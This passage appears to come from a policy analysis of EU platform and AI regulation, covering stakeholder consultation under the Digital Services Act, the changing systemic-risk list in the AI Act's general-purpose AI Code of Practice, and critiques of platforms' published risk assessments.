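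Participants who had followed the first assessments closely said that the companies had done little consultation, and that what they did was mostly "box-checking". Platforms often sent junior or communications staff to meetings, who could say little about how the company assessed risk. Researchers who shared their findings said that platforms seemed interested but never told them whether the work had made any difference.

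Some participants also felt that platforms had become harder to reach since the DSA took effect. Eder predicted this, and the study mentions the same possible reason, that companies fear giving away information that could be used against them. It also mentions the second Trump administration's opposition to much content moderation as a possible reason. The interviews cannot separate the effects of the two.

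Participants had more success with the Commission, though this depended on who they were. One researcher described a "privileged network" that both regulators and platforms contact first. It consists mainly of specialist digital rights and free speech organisations, many of them in or near Brussels. A representative of content moderators, who see how the rules work in practice, said that moderators are rarely invited to the relevant discussions. Another researcher recalled an open letter about the DSA from about 19 Romanian organisations and did not recognise any of their names.

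Money also affects the better-connected groups, most of which rely on private funders who can influence which topics they study. One participant described a funder that paid for two coalitions with opposing positions, which at least kept both sides in the debate. Others worried that large coalitions make their members think alike. A problem they all overlooked could then go unaddressed for several rounds of Eder's loop, because the companies would have no critic to answer.

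### Evidence for somebody else's agenda

Griffin also objects to what officials want from the groups they do invite. Many participants said the Commission collected evidence for priorities it had already chosen, especially illegal content, disinformation and child safety. It preferred large quantitative studies to personal accounts. One organisation planned to start working on children's rights because it thought this was the only topic officials would listen to, and hoped to use that work to raise the rights of women and transgender people.

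The Commission has a good reason to want numbers, since it may have to defend a fine in court against a wealthy company. That reason applies to proving a breach but is less convincing earlier, when people are deciding which harms deserve attention. If officials accept only evidence about risks they have already defined, critics can improve the measurements but have little influence over the definitions, which the loop was supposed to keep open.

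But some interviewees praised the Commission's efforts, and several thought that any consultation of such a varied group would disappoint some of its members. Correia de Carvalho and Griffin observe that the more positive comments came from three representatives of well-funded, well-connected organisations and a researcher whose consortium worked closely with the Commission. This fits Griffin's objection, although four people are too few to establish a pattern. One interviewee said that helping to enforce the DSA made it harder to criticise the Commission.

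### What participation has changed

The clearest changes participants reported came from outside the companies' own consultations. A digital rights organisation said formal complaints to regulators were probably its most successful tactic and had led platforms to make small but concrete changes. In October 2025, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom won a court order that requires Meta to let Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands make a chronological feed their default. The order altered the design of a recommendation system, which is the kind of change the risk duties are meant to encourage.

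Lawyers generally agree that the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA are too open-ended for anyone to enforce directly in court, so groups sue under more precise provisions of the Act. Some of them cite the risk duties in support, for example to persuade a judge to order a change for all users instead of a remedy for one.

This evidence counts against the view that publication alone gives outsiders influence. It is weaker evidence against Eder's full proposal, because the Commission has not made serious consultation a clear condition of compliance. But a 2024 Commission tender included monitoring how companies engage with outside groups, which suggests that officials look at this to some extent.

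The critics and the defender agree that the Commission should go much further. Correia de Carvalho and Griffin argue that an assessment is not "diligent", as Article 34 requires, if the company has ignored the people affected, and that the Commission should be ready to penalise companies that do this. Unlike Eder, they focus mainly on changing how regulators themselves consult. They recommend that regulators pay for travel, seek out groups that do not follow EU policy, accept personal testimony, and ask people what the priorities should be before collecting evidence on those priorities.

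Germany's national regulator has had a standing advisory board of outside experts and groups since 2024, and some participants considered this a helpful model. But the Commission alone enforces Articles 34 and 35, so a national board can advise on a platform's risk assessment only indirectly.

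## The dispute over rights and democracy in the AI Act's Code of Practice

The DSA requires platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights and public debate, and the argument is about how well they do it. For the AI Act, people have argued about whether model providers must assess these risks at all. Article 55 names no risks and leaves the list to a code of practice, so its drafters could decide how much attention to give discrimination or elections.

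The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on three drafts, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. The first draft required every signatory to assess the risk of discrimination, but the third allowed signatories to leave it out. The final text partly reversed this change, though some later commentators have misread how it did so.

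### Four versions of the list

A hypothetical example illustrates the changes. A provider's newest model rates job applications. Given 100 applications from each of two equally qualified groups, it recommends 60 people from the first group and 54 from the second. If a thousand companies use the model and each screens 500 applicants from the second group, 30 people per company miss out on an interview because of the gap, or 30,000 in total. An older, much smaller model has a gap of ten percentage points on the same test, compared with six for the newer one, but hardly anyone uses it.

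The first draft came out in November 2024. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, it covered six types of systemic risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

The recruitment gap would probably have fallen under the last type. Another law firm, Perkins Coie, reports that the draft treated manipulation as a risk to democratic values and human rights, with examples including disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". Knowledge can become oversimplified without anyone trying to mislead people. For example, public debate may get poorer if millions of voters ask the same chatbot about a pension reform and get the same simplified answer.

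The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave participants until 28 November, two weeks after publication, to comment in writing. The second draft followed on 19 December.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed five "selected" risks that signatories had to treat as systemic. It moved automated AI research under loss of human oversight and kept discrimination on the list, but only if it was illegal and large in scale. A note said that this did not cover the lawful exercise of free expression. The manipulation entry mentioned election interference and "harmful distortions of public discourse". The draft also listed "additional risks for consideration", which signatories had to consider but did not have to classify as systemic. These included invasions of privacy, child sexual abuse material, intimate images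 shared without consent, and any other large-scale harm to fundamental rights or democratic processes.

The third draft, in March 2025, removed discrimination from the compulsory risks, leaving four. A later policy brief, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), dates this change to the second draft, but the text of that draft shows otherwise. In the third draft, the additional risks became "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reported that these now included discrimination and risks to freedom of expression, privacy and democratic processes.

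The third draft also required signatories to define risk tiers only for the four compulsory risks. Tiers are levels of danger, and signatories had to say which level they would consider unacceptable. They therefore had to decide how much help with a biological weapon was too much, but not how large the recruitment gap could get.

| Version | Discrimination | Privacy and other rights | Democratic processes |
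|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Among the six main risks | Not a main risk of their own | Part of the manipulation risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory if illegal and large-scale | "Additional" | Compulsory as part of manipulation, otherwise "additional" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional | Optional, apart from manipulation |
| Final text, July 2025 | Signatories must examine it but may exclude it | Signatories must examine them but may exclude them | As for discrimination, apart from manipulation |

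### What Measure 2.1 still requires

The chairs and vice-chairs, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), set out the final rules in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Appendix 1.4 contains four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Every signatory must assess all four. Measure 2.1 also requires signatories to search for other systemic risks. For the recruitment gap, the search would work like this:

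1. The provider lists the risks that could come from its model and might be systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, freedom of expression, privacy, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The provider therefore has to consider discrimination, along with any reported incidents and relevant information from the AI Office.
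2. The provider checks the risk against Appendix 1.2, which names three "essential characteristics" taken from the Act's definition. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. A gap that a thousand companies import with the model clearly meets the last condition.
3. The provider decides whether the risk is systemic. Here it could point out that the old, small model discriminates even more, so the problem is not specific to the most advanced models, and drop the risk.
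4. If the provider keeps the risk, it has to develop scenarios, analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, just as it does for cyber offence.

The final text requires signatories to look for risks to fundamental rights and democracy, so calling these risks "optional" is inaccurate. A signatory can still conclude that it has found none that qualify as systemic, but it cannot rule out the risk of biological weapons in this way. Torchio and Goodger note that signatories must document the process, so the AI Office can check their reasons.

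Torchio and Goodger go too far, though, when they welcome the final Code for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks. The separate list of optional risks has gone, but Appendix 1.4 still gives four risks a special status. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) makes the opposite mistake when it says that the Code mentions democracy only under harmful manipulation. Appendix 1.1 mentions it too. The organisation's basic complaint is still correct, because the Code makes assessing a threat to democracy compulsory only if the threat involves manipulation.

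The meaning of manipulation also narrowed. The final text describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It says that a model's powers of persuasion could undermine democratic processes, but omits the second draft's references to election interference and public discourse and the first draft's concern about oversimplified knowledge. The description clearly covers a campaign that uses a model to deceive voters, but not a chatbot that gives everyone the same simplified answer about pensions, because nobody is distorting beliefs strategically. A provider would consider the chatbot's effect only in the wider search for systemic risks, where it could decide that the effect is not systemic.

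### The legislators' letter

In late March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who negotiated for the member states during Spain's Council presidency. The others were current and former members of the Parliament, and the parliamentary signatories came from four political groups. They wrote that the legislators had never intended to make addressing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary.

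Their legal argument distinguishes which models the duties cover from which risks the providers of those models must assess. In their view, a model's capabilities or reach determines only whether the duties cover it. The provider of a covered model must then assess every kind of harm in the Act's definition, including harm to fundamental rights and to society. The DSA works this way, since the number of users determines which platforms have duties but does not limit the risks they must study. The letter accused the drafters of confusing the two. It also argued that only the legislature may make the essential rules of an EU law, so a code could not narrow them.

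The Act gives this reading some support. Recital 110 lists bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model partly because it has many users, and it would be odd to regulate a provider because its model is widely used but ignore the harms caused by that wide use.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By the company's account, R1 was trained with too little computing power to cross the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate it. If DeepSeek had then signed the third draft, it could have avoided any serious work on bias or privacy, although several data protection authorities were already investigating its app.

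The word "specific" in Article 3(65) is a problem for the legislators' reading. The article defines the risk, not just the model, and requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On the legislators' reading, those words have almost no effect once a model is covered. What negotiators say they meant carries less weight than what they wrote, and a recital cannot override an article. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights, so a reading that always excludes them would also ignore part of the text. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

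*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, makes an argument that does not depend on this reading. It cites research showing that larger language models can understand African-American English better than smaller ones and yet be more prejudiced against its speakers. A harm that grows as models improve could count as "specific" even on a strict reading. The recruitment gap in the example would not, because the weaker model does worse. On the strict reading, then, whether each kind of discrimination is covered should depend on the evidence about that kind of bias, which is roughly what the final text's search is supposed to establish.

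Other critics relied on international agreement, because Article 56 requires codes to take account of international approaches. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI covers discrimination and privacy, and that the drafters of recital 110 took nearly all of the recital from that code. They add that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the safety work on the Code of Practice, also led the International AI Safety Report, which discusses bias and privacy. The report's discussion shows that experts consider these harms serious, but not that the harms are specific to the most capable models, since the report covers general-purpose AI as a whole.

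### The drafters' reasons for a short list

In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, because they read the definition of systemic risk as centred on risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the Act's computing threshold. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to limit the duties, and to state clearly that these apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

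This makes sense of a law that puts heavy duties on a few companies. If any form of discrimination counted, it would be hard to explain why the provider of the big model must assess its six-point gap while the provider of the small one may ignore a ten-point gap. The critics can answer that the big model's gap deprives 30,000 people of an interview. The two sides disagree partly about whether a model's danger compared with other models matters more than the number of people it affects.

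The second draft gave a more practical reason. Its drafters chose risks that international frameworks recognised, that providers could assess at the level of the model, and that existing methods could at least partly measure. These conditions are sensible for a duty that companies must carry out within months, but they do not explain why discrimination later disappeared from the compulsory list, because the drafters had applied them in December 2024 and kept discrimination on it. Researchers have measured bias in models for years, using methods that are better established than any for measuring the chance that humans lose control of a model.

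By March 2025 the chairs were also arguing that other laws deal with these risks better. In an explanation quoted in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, they said they also wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter's signatories, including 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, replied that all but one of those frameworks made no serious attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse material. If so, building on them would carry the same omissions into the Code. This is close to Edelman's legal endogeneity, except that the drafters said openly that they were building on company practice.

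Companies, especially foreign ones, also put pressure on the drafters by strongly opposing strict rules on copyright and risk and repeatedly threatening not to sign, according to Torchio and Goodger. The US administration lobbied on the same side. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that companies had privileged access to meetings and special workshops. The European Partnership for Democracy found that 11% of participants came from civil society and nearly half from industry, and complained that small organisations could hardly meet the deadlines. The drafters' reading of "specific" may still be correct, but these accounts make it harder to believe that legal interpretation alone moved discrimination off the list, when the definition had been the same in all three drafts.

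Other critics thought the Code demanded too much. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the third draft added duties the Act does not contain, such as having outside evaluators assess a model before its release. A code may explain the law but not amend or supplement it. Ebers also objects that academics, many without legal training, were writing what would in practice become EU law, without input from the Parliament or oversight by member states.

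Ebers did not discuss the risk list, but the principle applies in both directions, since a code that drops a harm the Act requires providers to assess changes the law as much as one that adds a duty. The AI Office seems to have seen the problem early. In a note in the second draft, it said that every provider, including those that do not sign the code, must apply the same definition of systemic risk, and that parts of the list might fit better in its own guidelines. The 2026 amendments have since eased one of Ebers's concerns, because the Commission can no longer give a code general validity across the EU.

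### Who signed

If the drafters shortened the list to win signatures, they mostly succeeded. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the risk list. According to Torchio and Goodger, Meta was the only one of the largest companies to refuse. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, made the same objection as Ebers, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

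A provider that does not sign the code still has all the duties of Article 55, so the European Partnership for Democracy overstates the problem when it concludes that large companies can opt out without consequence. Meta could even have to assess a longer list of risks if the Commission or a court agreed with the legislators about what the Act means.

The 2026 amendments to the Act changed the Code's legal standing but not its risk list. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, and Torchio and Goodger expect the next one by 2027 at the latest. They want it to strengthen the Code's coverage of fundamental rights and to provide for reports to the AI Office before a model is released.

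### Whether other laws cover the same harms

The third draft listed the laws that its authors expected to deal with rights: the rest of the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest digital companies. CDT found gaps in each of these laws.

The AI Act's other rules mostly concern finished systems. The Act lists recruitment software as a high-risk use, so a company that builds a screening tool on a general-purpose model will have to manage risks to fundamental rights when those rules start to apply in December 2027. But the company may be unable to remove a bias that lies in the model itself. CDT adds that the draft code did not require the model's provider to tell such companies what it had done to detect bias. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared models to car engines, which regulators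 hold to a common safety standard so that they don't have to certify every car built around one.

Many other products are not high-risk under the Act. For example, a manager might paste 40 applications into a general chatbot and ask for the best five, even though its provider may never have intended it for recruitment. Carey calls this a blind spot, because the Act recognises systemic risk in the model but imposes few duties on most systems through which the risk would reach people.

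The remaining laws are narrower. The DSA's risk duties cover only designated platforms and search engines, so they do not apply to a model provider that runs neither. The Digital Markets Act applies to companies designated as gatekeepers and requires no assessment of fundamental rights. Data protection law applies to many models, but European regulators have said they must decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

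The argument based on other laws is therefore strongest where a specific use is already regulated. An employer that rejects people because of their ethnicity breaks equality law whatever software it used, and the victims can sue. The argument is weaker for harms spread thinly over many uses, where each company sees a small part of the harm and only the model's provider could see all of it. A duty on providers would add the most protection against these harms.

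### Carey and Kusche on uncertainty and rights

Carey is more interested in why the Act left the list of risks to a code than in which risks are on it. In Carey's account, legislators did not know what dangers general-purpose models would bring, and they used "systemic risk" as a legal term for what they did not know. The concept then made that uncertainty a permanent part of the law. The standard for high-impact capabilities moves whenever somebody releases a better model. The computing threshold is also based on earlier models, and the Commission can correct it only after it has proved unsuitable for newer ones.

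Carey compares this with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets. Legislators relied on the scientific view that letting small fish escape would protect stocks. Experts then began to question whether catching the large ones was any better, because it damaged the genetic stock. A law based on science has to change when the science does, and Carey argues that the science of advanced AI may not yet be good enough for legislators to get even a first answer from it. Carey still thinks regulation is essential and objects only to this category. A fixed list in the Act would have provided more certainty, but it could have been wrong for years.

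Carey objects that the companies that create the risks were among those who filled the gap. They helped to write the Code and now apply it to their own models. Carey expects them to concentrate on risks that they can quantify and model, because they have the technical expertise. As an example, Carey notes that the Code demoted fundamental rights to types of risk "for potential consideration".

That example fits only partly, because the wording comes from the third draft and the final text restored a duty to examine rights. A preference for numbers also cannot explain why loss of control was compulsory and discrimination was not. Carey's broader point about delegation is more convincing. Independent chairs wrote the list, but in the third step of Measure 2.1 each provider decides which of the remaining risks are systemic. Each provider also writes its own criteria for what is acceptable for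 the four compulsory risks.

The sociologist Isabel Kusche, on whose work Carey draws, doubts that fundamental rights can define a risk. The AI Act treats almost every possible harm, including harm to democracy and the environment, as harm to a right. But the law allows many restrictions on rights as long as they are proportionate, so a right does not set a fixed limit the way a maximum dose of radiation does.

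In older risk regulation, experts were meant to estimate how likely a nuclear plant was to fail, and politicians were meant to decide whether the benefits justified the danger. Kusche accepts that these tasks were never completely separate. With rights, they can't be separated even at the start. Testers can establish that the recruitment model has a six-point gap, but to report a serious risk to equality they must first decide how much inequality is serious. Adding the term "systemic risk" extends this problem to nearly any kind of harm, and mainly adds a concern with scale.

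Before drafting of the Code began, Kusche predicted that its drafters would have to make these value judgements, probably without a systematic way to rank the values. The drafting history largely supports this prediction. The chairs cited capabilities, existing practice and other laws when they moved discrimination below manipulation. Those reasons concern who should deal with a harm and how, not whether unfair treatment of 30,000 applicants matters less than a campaign to mislead the same number of voters. Readers may still take the order of the final list as a ranking of importance.

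### Whether both complaints can be right

Critics of the Code fault it for leaving out the contested values that critics of the DSA did not want in corporate risk management. If Griffin is right that a platform's assessment of civic discourse is a political choice disguised as a technical finding, it seems strange to demand the same assessment from OpenAI or Google.

Mostly, different people make the two complaints. The legal scholars Griffin and Palumbo question what risk management can do, whereas CDT and the legislators want providers to do more of it. But ARTICLE 19 belongs to both groups. It protested when Breton used the DSA to press platforms about lawful posts, and it signed the letter demanding that the Code cover fundamental rights. Its position is coherent because it wanted official guidelines on what the DSA's duties mean and never wanted those duties abolished.

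Both complaints also rest on the premise that deciding what counts as a risk is a political act. A platform that rates the wrongful removal of political posts as a minor harm gives those posts little weight in its assessment, and a provider that decides bias is not a systemic risk gives bias none, whatever other laws require. In both cases, people outside the company may never learn that it made a choice, so depoliticization can occur whether a risk is included in the assessment or left out.

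Griffin and CDT disagree about the remedy. Suppose the next version of the Code required providers to assess discrimination as a risk and set tiers for it. A provider would have to say how large a gap is unacceptable, perhaps five points or ten. Griffin would expect it to pick a number that its model already meets. CDT would argue that a stated limit is better than none, because the AI Office can then ask why the provider chose ten. Both could be right, and the outcome would depend on whether anyone challenged the number.

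Outsiders are badly placed to scrutinise providers' risk assessments under the AI Act. Under the DSA they can read published assessments and audit reports, and researchers can request data, though even the DSA's defenders think this is too little. Signatories of the Code publish at most a summary of their results, and some models are exempt even from that. Adding civic discourse to the Code would therefore give providers the power that Griffin and Palumbo worry about, with less of the public argument that Eder hopes for. Anyone who shares the worry about providers' power but wants civic discourse added should also want more disclosure. CDT asked for both a longer list of risks and more disclosure, and criticised the Code's third draft for making publication the exception.

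Critics of the Code often speak of "fundamental rights and democracy" together, but the objection to the DSA applies more strongly to some of the issues this phrase covers than to others. Child sexual abuse material is a crime throughout the EU, and the Code's second draft covered only illegal discrimination. Courts have interpreted both, and a provider can test for them without its own theory of a good society. The argument about the word "specific" would apply to a requirement to assess these risks, but Griffin's argument would apply much less.

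The European Partnership for Democracy wants the Code to follow the DSA by adding "civic discourse and electoral processes" as a separate risk category. It also suggests that models should favour "verified, non-partisan data sources" in civic uses and restrict some features, such as making deepfakes, during elections. A limit on deepfakes of candidates is fairly easy to define. Deciding which sources are non-partisan is harder, because a provider would have to judge newspapers, campaign groups and perhaps governments, and apply its decisions to every product built on its model. The Commission would supervise those decisions, so the fear of indirect state control over lawful speech would extend from platforms to models.

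## Do published assessments and audits address the contested questions?

Companies published the first DSA risk assessments and audits, for nineteen services, in November 2024. By December 2026 most had published a third set. Critics expected companies to answer political questions in these reports without saying so, and to blame users more than the design of their services. Defenders expected outsiders to find the gaps and companies to close them. So far the critics have been mostly right about civic discourse, but companies have made real changes on child safety, which supports the defenders' view.

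### How X and Google handle civic discourse

In its August 2025 report, X (2025) lists dangers to civic discourse and elections, among them false information, voter intimidation, foreign interference and government surveillance. It does not define civic discourse itself. X then scores the danger in five steps:

1. The probability is "possible". X acted on few posts that users had reported under this heading, and the year's elections carried less risk than the European Parliament elections of the year before.
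2. The severity is "high", because intimidation and false information can keep people from taking part and politics is among the most discussed topics on X. The harm is "possibly remediable", since a Community Note, a correction that users write, can add context to a false post.
3. Together these give a medium inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards.
4. The safeguards are "defined", X's label for measures that it has documented and can repeat.
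5. The remaining risk is medium, which makes it a "Tier 2" priority. It is lower than the year before.

X removed the exact number of posts, along with most such figures, from the public version. The count would be a poor measure anyway, because it comes from a form for reporting illegal content, and someone whose feed shows only one side of an argument has no illegal post to report.

The scores are also hard to follow. X rates inherent risk as medium and safeguards as "defined" for both civic discourse and a group of other fundamental rights, yet it rates the remaining risk as medium for civic discourse and low for the other rights. X multiplies numerical scores, and different numbers may share a label, which could explain the difference, but neither passage gives the numbers.

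X mentions that users may end up in echo chambers, which "may stifle healthy debate", but its measures for civic discourse address misleading posts, fake accounts, voting information and election monitoring. In a general chapter on recommendations, X concedes that its algorithm may reduce the reach of varied sources. Its remedies are to keep rule-breaking posts out of recommendations and to let users choose a feed that does not use their personal data, and it does not consider changing what the default feed prioritises.

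Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) covers YouTube, Search and three other services. It uses 42 "risk statements", short descriptions of possible harm, some of which concern civic discourse. For each one, Google estimates the severity and probability, reviews its safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. Google concludes that its measures address the highest inherent risks.

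Google puts civic discourse on YouTube under content moderation, with the heading "Addressing Civic-Discourse-Related Violative Content". "Violative" content is content that breaks YouTube's rules, so Google treats the problem mainly as one of finding and removing bad videos. It deals with potentially addictive behaviour in minors under service design, so it evidently can treat design as a source of risk.

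Neither X nor Google presents its business model as a cause of harm to public debate. X treats advertising as a way for rule-breaking ads to reach users, and its main response to election risks is a ban on political ads in the EU. Google says in its foreword that safe, high-quality services attract users and so help the company succeed. This is true of some harms, such as scams, because few people want to use a service full of them, but it is less clearly true of divisive political videos, which may keep people watching.

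Google also says that, "absent regulatory guidance", it based its method partly on how companies assess enterprise risk. Griffin and Fornasari had inferred this influence from a standard that Meta cited. Both companies still use the "bad actors" language that Griffin and Fornasari found in the first reports.

### Thirteen threats and a low mark

Reich and Calabrese (2025), in *Beyond Disinformation*, examined the first published reports of Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X. They work for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD). They defined civic discourse themselves as a process through which people inform themselves and reason together about the options open to their communities. From this definition they derived 13 threats, including polarisation, news avoidance, deepfakes and the hidden suppression of civic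 speech.

They found that the companies wrote mostly about elections and disinformation. TikTok did not mention echo chambers, polarisation or the role of influencers in elections. Google recognised more of the 13 threats, including harm to inclusivity and the removal or downranking of content, but explained little about how its algorithms choose "authoritative" sources. Meta scored 122 separate risks, but its Instagram report was essentially a copy of its Facebook report, although influencers matter far more on Instagram.

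Liberties and EPD's follow-up, *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), added LinkedIn and rated the reports published in late 2025 on a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong". The ratings covered whether a company examined its own design as a cause, how broadly it understood civic discourse, whether an outsider could check that its measures worked, and how open it was about its staff and consultations.

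| Company | Own design as a cause | Breadth of civic discourse | Checkable measures | Staff and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No company scored above "limited", the middle of the scale, on anything. Liberties and EPD conclude that companies mention engagement and monetisation in the abstract but rarely examine them as main causes of harm. What To Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* reviewed the third-year reports of seven social media services and similarly found that none had adequately assessed the risks of its monetisation services, although the companies had launched or closed several such features during the year.

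These ratings depend on a view of what public debate should be. One of Reich and Calabrese's 13 threats is a lack of trust in governments, the media and platforms. Griffin would ask whether people might have good reasons for that distrust. A company may have left it out through carelessness or because it disagreed that distrust is a threat. X treats content moderation as a risk to free expression, which Reich and Calabrese call a "radical departure". But their own list includes the suppression of civic speech, and Article 34 protects freedom of expression. X gave a different answer to a question that the law leaves open.

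Liberties and EPD found no company that published a starting figure, a measured result, or a reason for preferring one measure to another. This finding does not depend on anyone's view of democracy. If X says that echo chambers are a danger, it should be able to say how common they are and whether its measures reduce them. Even someone who shares X's view of free speech would learn little about this from its report.

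A narrow definition can also have practical consequences, because a risk that a company leaves out gets no score and needs no safeguard. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), TikTok defined its risks to elections and civic discourse in a way that left out coordinated fake activity and manipulation of its recommendation algorithm. After the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, local groups accused TikTok, rightly or not, of amplifying the unexpected winner.

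### Missing evidence on fundamental rights

Fundamental rights have clearer legal definitions than civic discourse, so companies ought to find them easier to assess. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) tested this on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. For ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), it compared the assessments from 2023, 2024 and 2025 with recommendations it had earlier written with Access Now. It found five gaps:

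- Companies did not explain how they arrived at individual scores.
- They assessed rights less carefully than other risks, and did not properly assess how their own safeguards affect rights.
- They gave little relevant data to support their claims.
- They did not show how consultation had changed anything.
- They paid too little attention to differences between EU countries and languages.

TikTok, for example, rated the remaining risk to all fundamental rights together as "medium". It named five rights as the most relevant but did not score them separately, so a reader cannot tell whether TikTok is more worried about privacy or free expression. Those two may call for opposite measures. A company that searches private messages for abuse protects some people by reading the messages of others. The single score hides the kind of weighting that Griffin says risk assessment conceals.

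ECNL also found that none of the five platforms meaningfully assessed its effect on privacy and data protection. YouTube discussed outsiders gaining access to user data and said it does not sell personal information, but it did not assess how its own profiling and ad targeting affect users. This supports Griffin's claim that companies will not examine their main source of income. The law on privacy and data protection is well developed, so vague terms cannot excuse the omission.

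Some companies published figures, but these often measured something other than what was in dispute. X reported that its label for restricting a post's reach was about 99% accurate, based on the share of appeals it rejected. Users appeal about 2% of these labels, and X reverses its decision in 1% of those appeals. For 10,000 labelled posts, that means 200 appeals, of which X rejects 198. The figure doesn't measure whether the other 9,800 labels were correct, or how many harmful posts never got a label.

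Other figures may make moderation look worse than it is. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions after 483,750 complaints, or 51%. TikTok restored about 1.3 million items after some 3 million complaints, while reporting that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. ECNL treats these reversals as a high error rate that the companies should have discussed. But people mostly complain when they think they have a good case, so the error rate across all decisions is probably much lower. If TikTok had removed 100 million items and 98% of the removals were right, 2 million would have been wrong, more than it restored, so the accuracy rate and the number of restored items could both be correct. ECNL is still right that a risk assessment should explain how the two figures fit together, because a reader who sees only the 98% will not realize that TikTok wrongly removed a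 million or more items.

The lack of moderators for some languages may matter most for public debate. According to its October 2025 transparency report, X had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages. A company cannot judge risks to a country's political debate very well if none of its moderators read the language. TikTok wrote that it takes local and linguistic differences into account but gave no evidence of this.

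ECNL does report some progress. In the first round, most companies had no separate section on fundamental rights; by the third, all but YouTube had one. More of them also acknowledged that automated moderation can itself harm rights. ECNL thinks the structure and readability improved, but the content improved little. A defender could reply that a company has to name a problem before anyone can ask for figures about it. If so, the figures should appear in the next round or two.

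### Opposite choices under one law

Comparing one year's reports with the next also reveals political choices. *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) compared the 2024 and 2025 reports after the US government had pressured platforms to relax their rules on hate speech and misinformation.

In early 2025, Meta changed its rules to allow more derogatory language, especially about immigrants and transgender people. Meta said in its report that this would allow more public debate and reduce excessive enforcement, and that it had assessed the risks beforehand and taken suitable measures. It also wrote that society has no consensus on what misinformation is or what to do about it. Google replaced the words "misinformation" and "disinformation" with "misleading information". YouTube had removed gender identity from its hate speech policy but did not mention this in its report,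 and LinkedIn did not mention a similar change. TikTok, by contrast, added gender identity to its list of hate speech categories.

Under the same duty in the same two articles, all these companies could tighten, relax or quietly drop a protection and present the result as adequate risk management. This strongly supports Griffin and Palumbo. Meta's remark about consensus fits the theory less well, because Griffin expects companies to hide disagreement behind technical language, but Meta cited the disagreement as a reason to do less.

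This also gives the defenders some support, because Bernard could trace the changes only because the DSA makes companies publish a report every year. The rules on hate speech were already public, but the reports added the companies' justifications. Critics can now hold Meta to its statement that it assessed the risks first. Bernard warns against reading too much into an omission, since a company may have shortened its text or ended the programme it used to describe.

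### Scores that change from year to year

Comparisons of this kind are getting harder, and companies have never used the same scales. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) shows this for the 2024 reports of the main social media platforms. Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google published no scale. The scales can also be ordered in opposite directions. Facebook put child sexual abuse material in tier 5 before safeguards and tier 2 after them, so a higher tier means more danger, whereas X puts the most serious risks in Tier 1. A "Tier 2" risk is therefore fairly safe in Facebook's report but of medium concern in X's.

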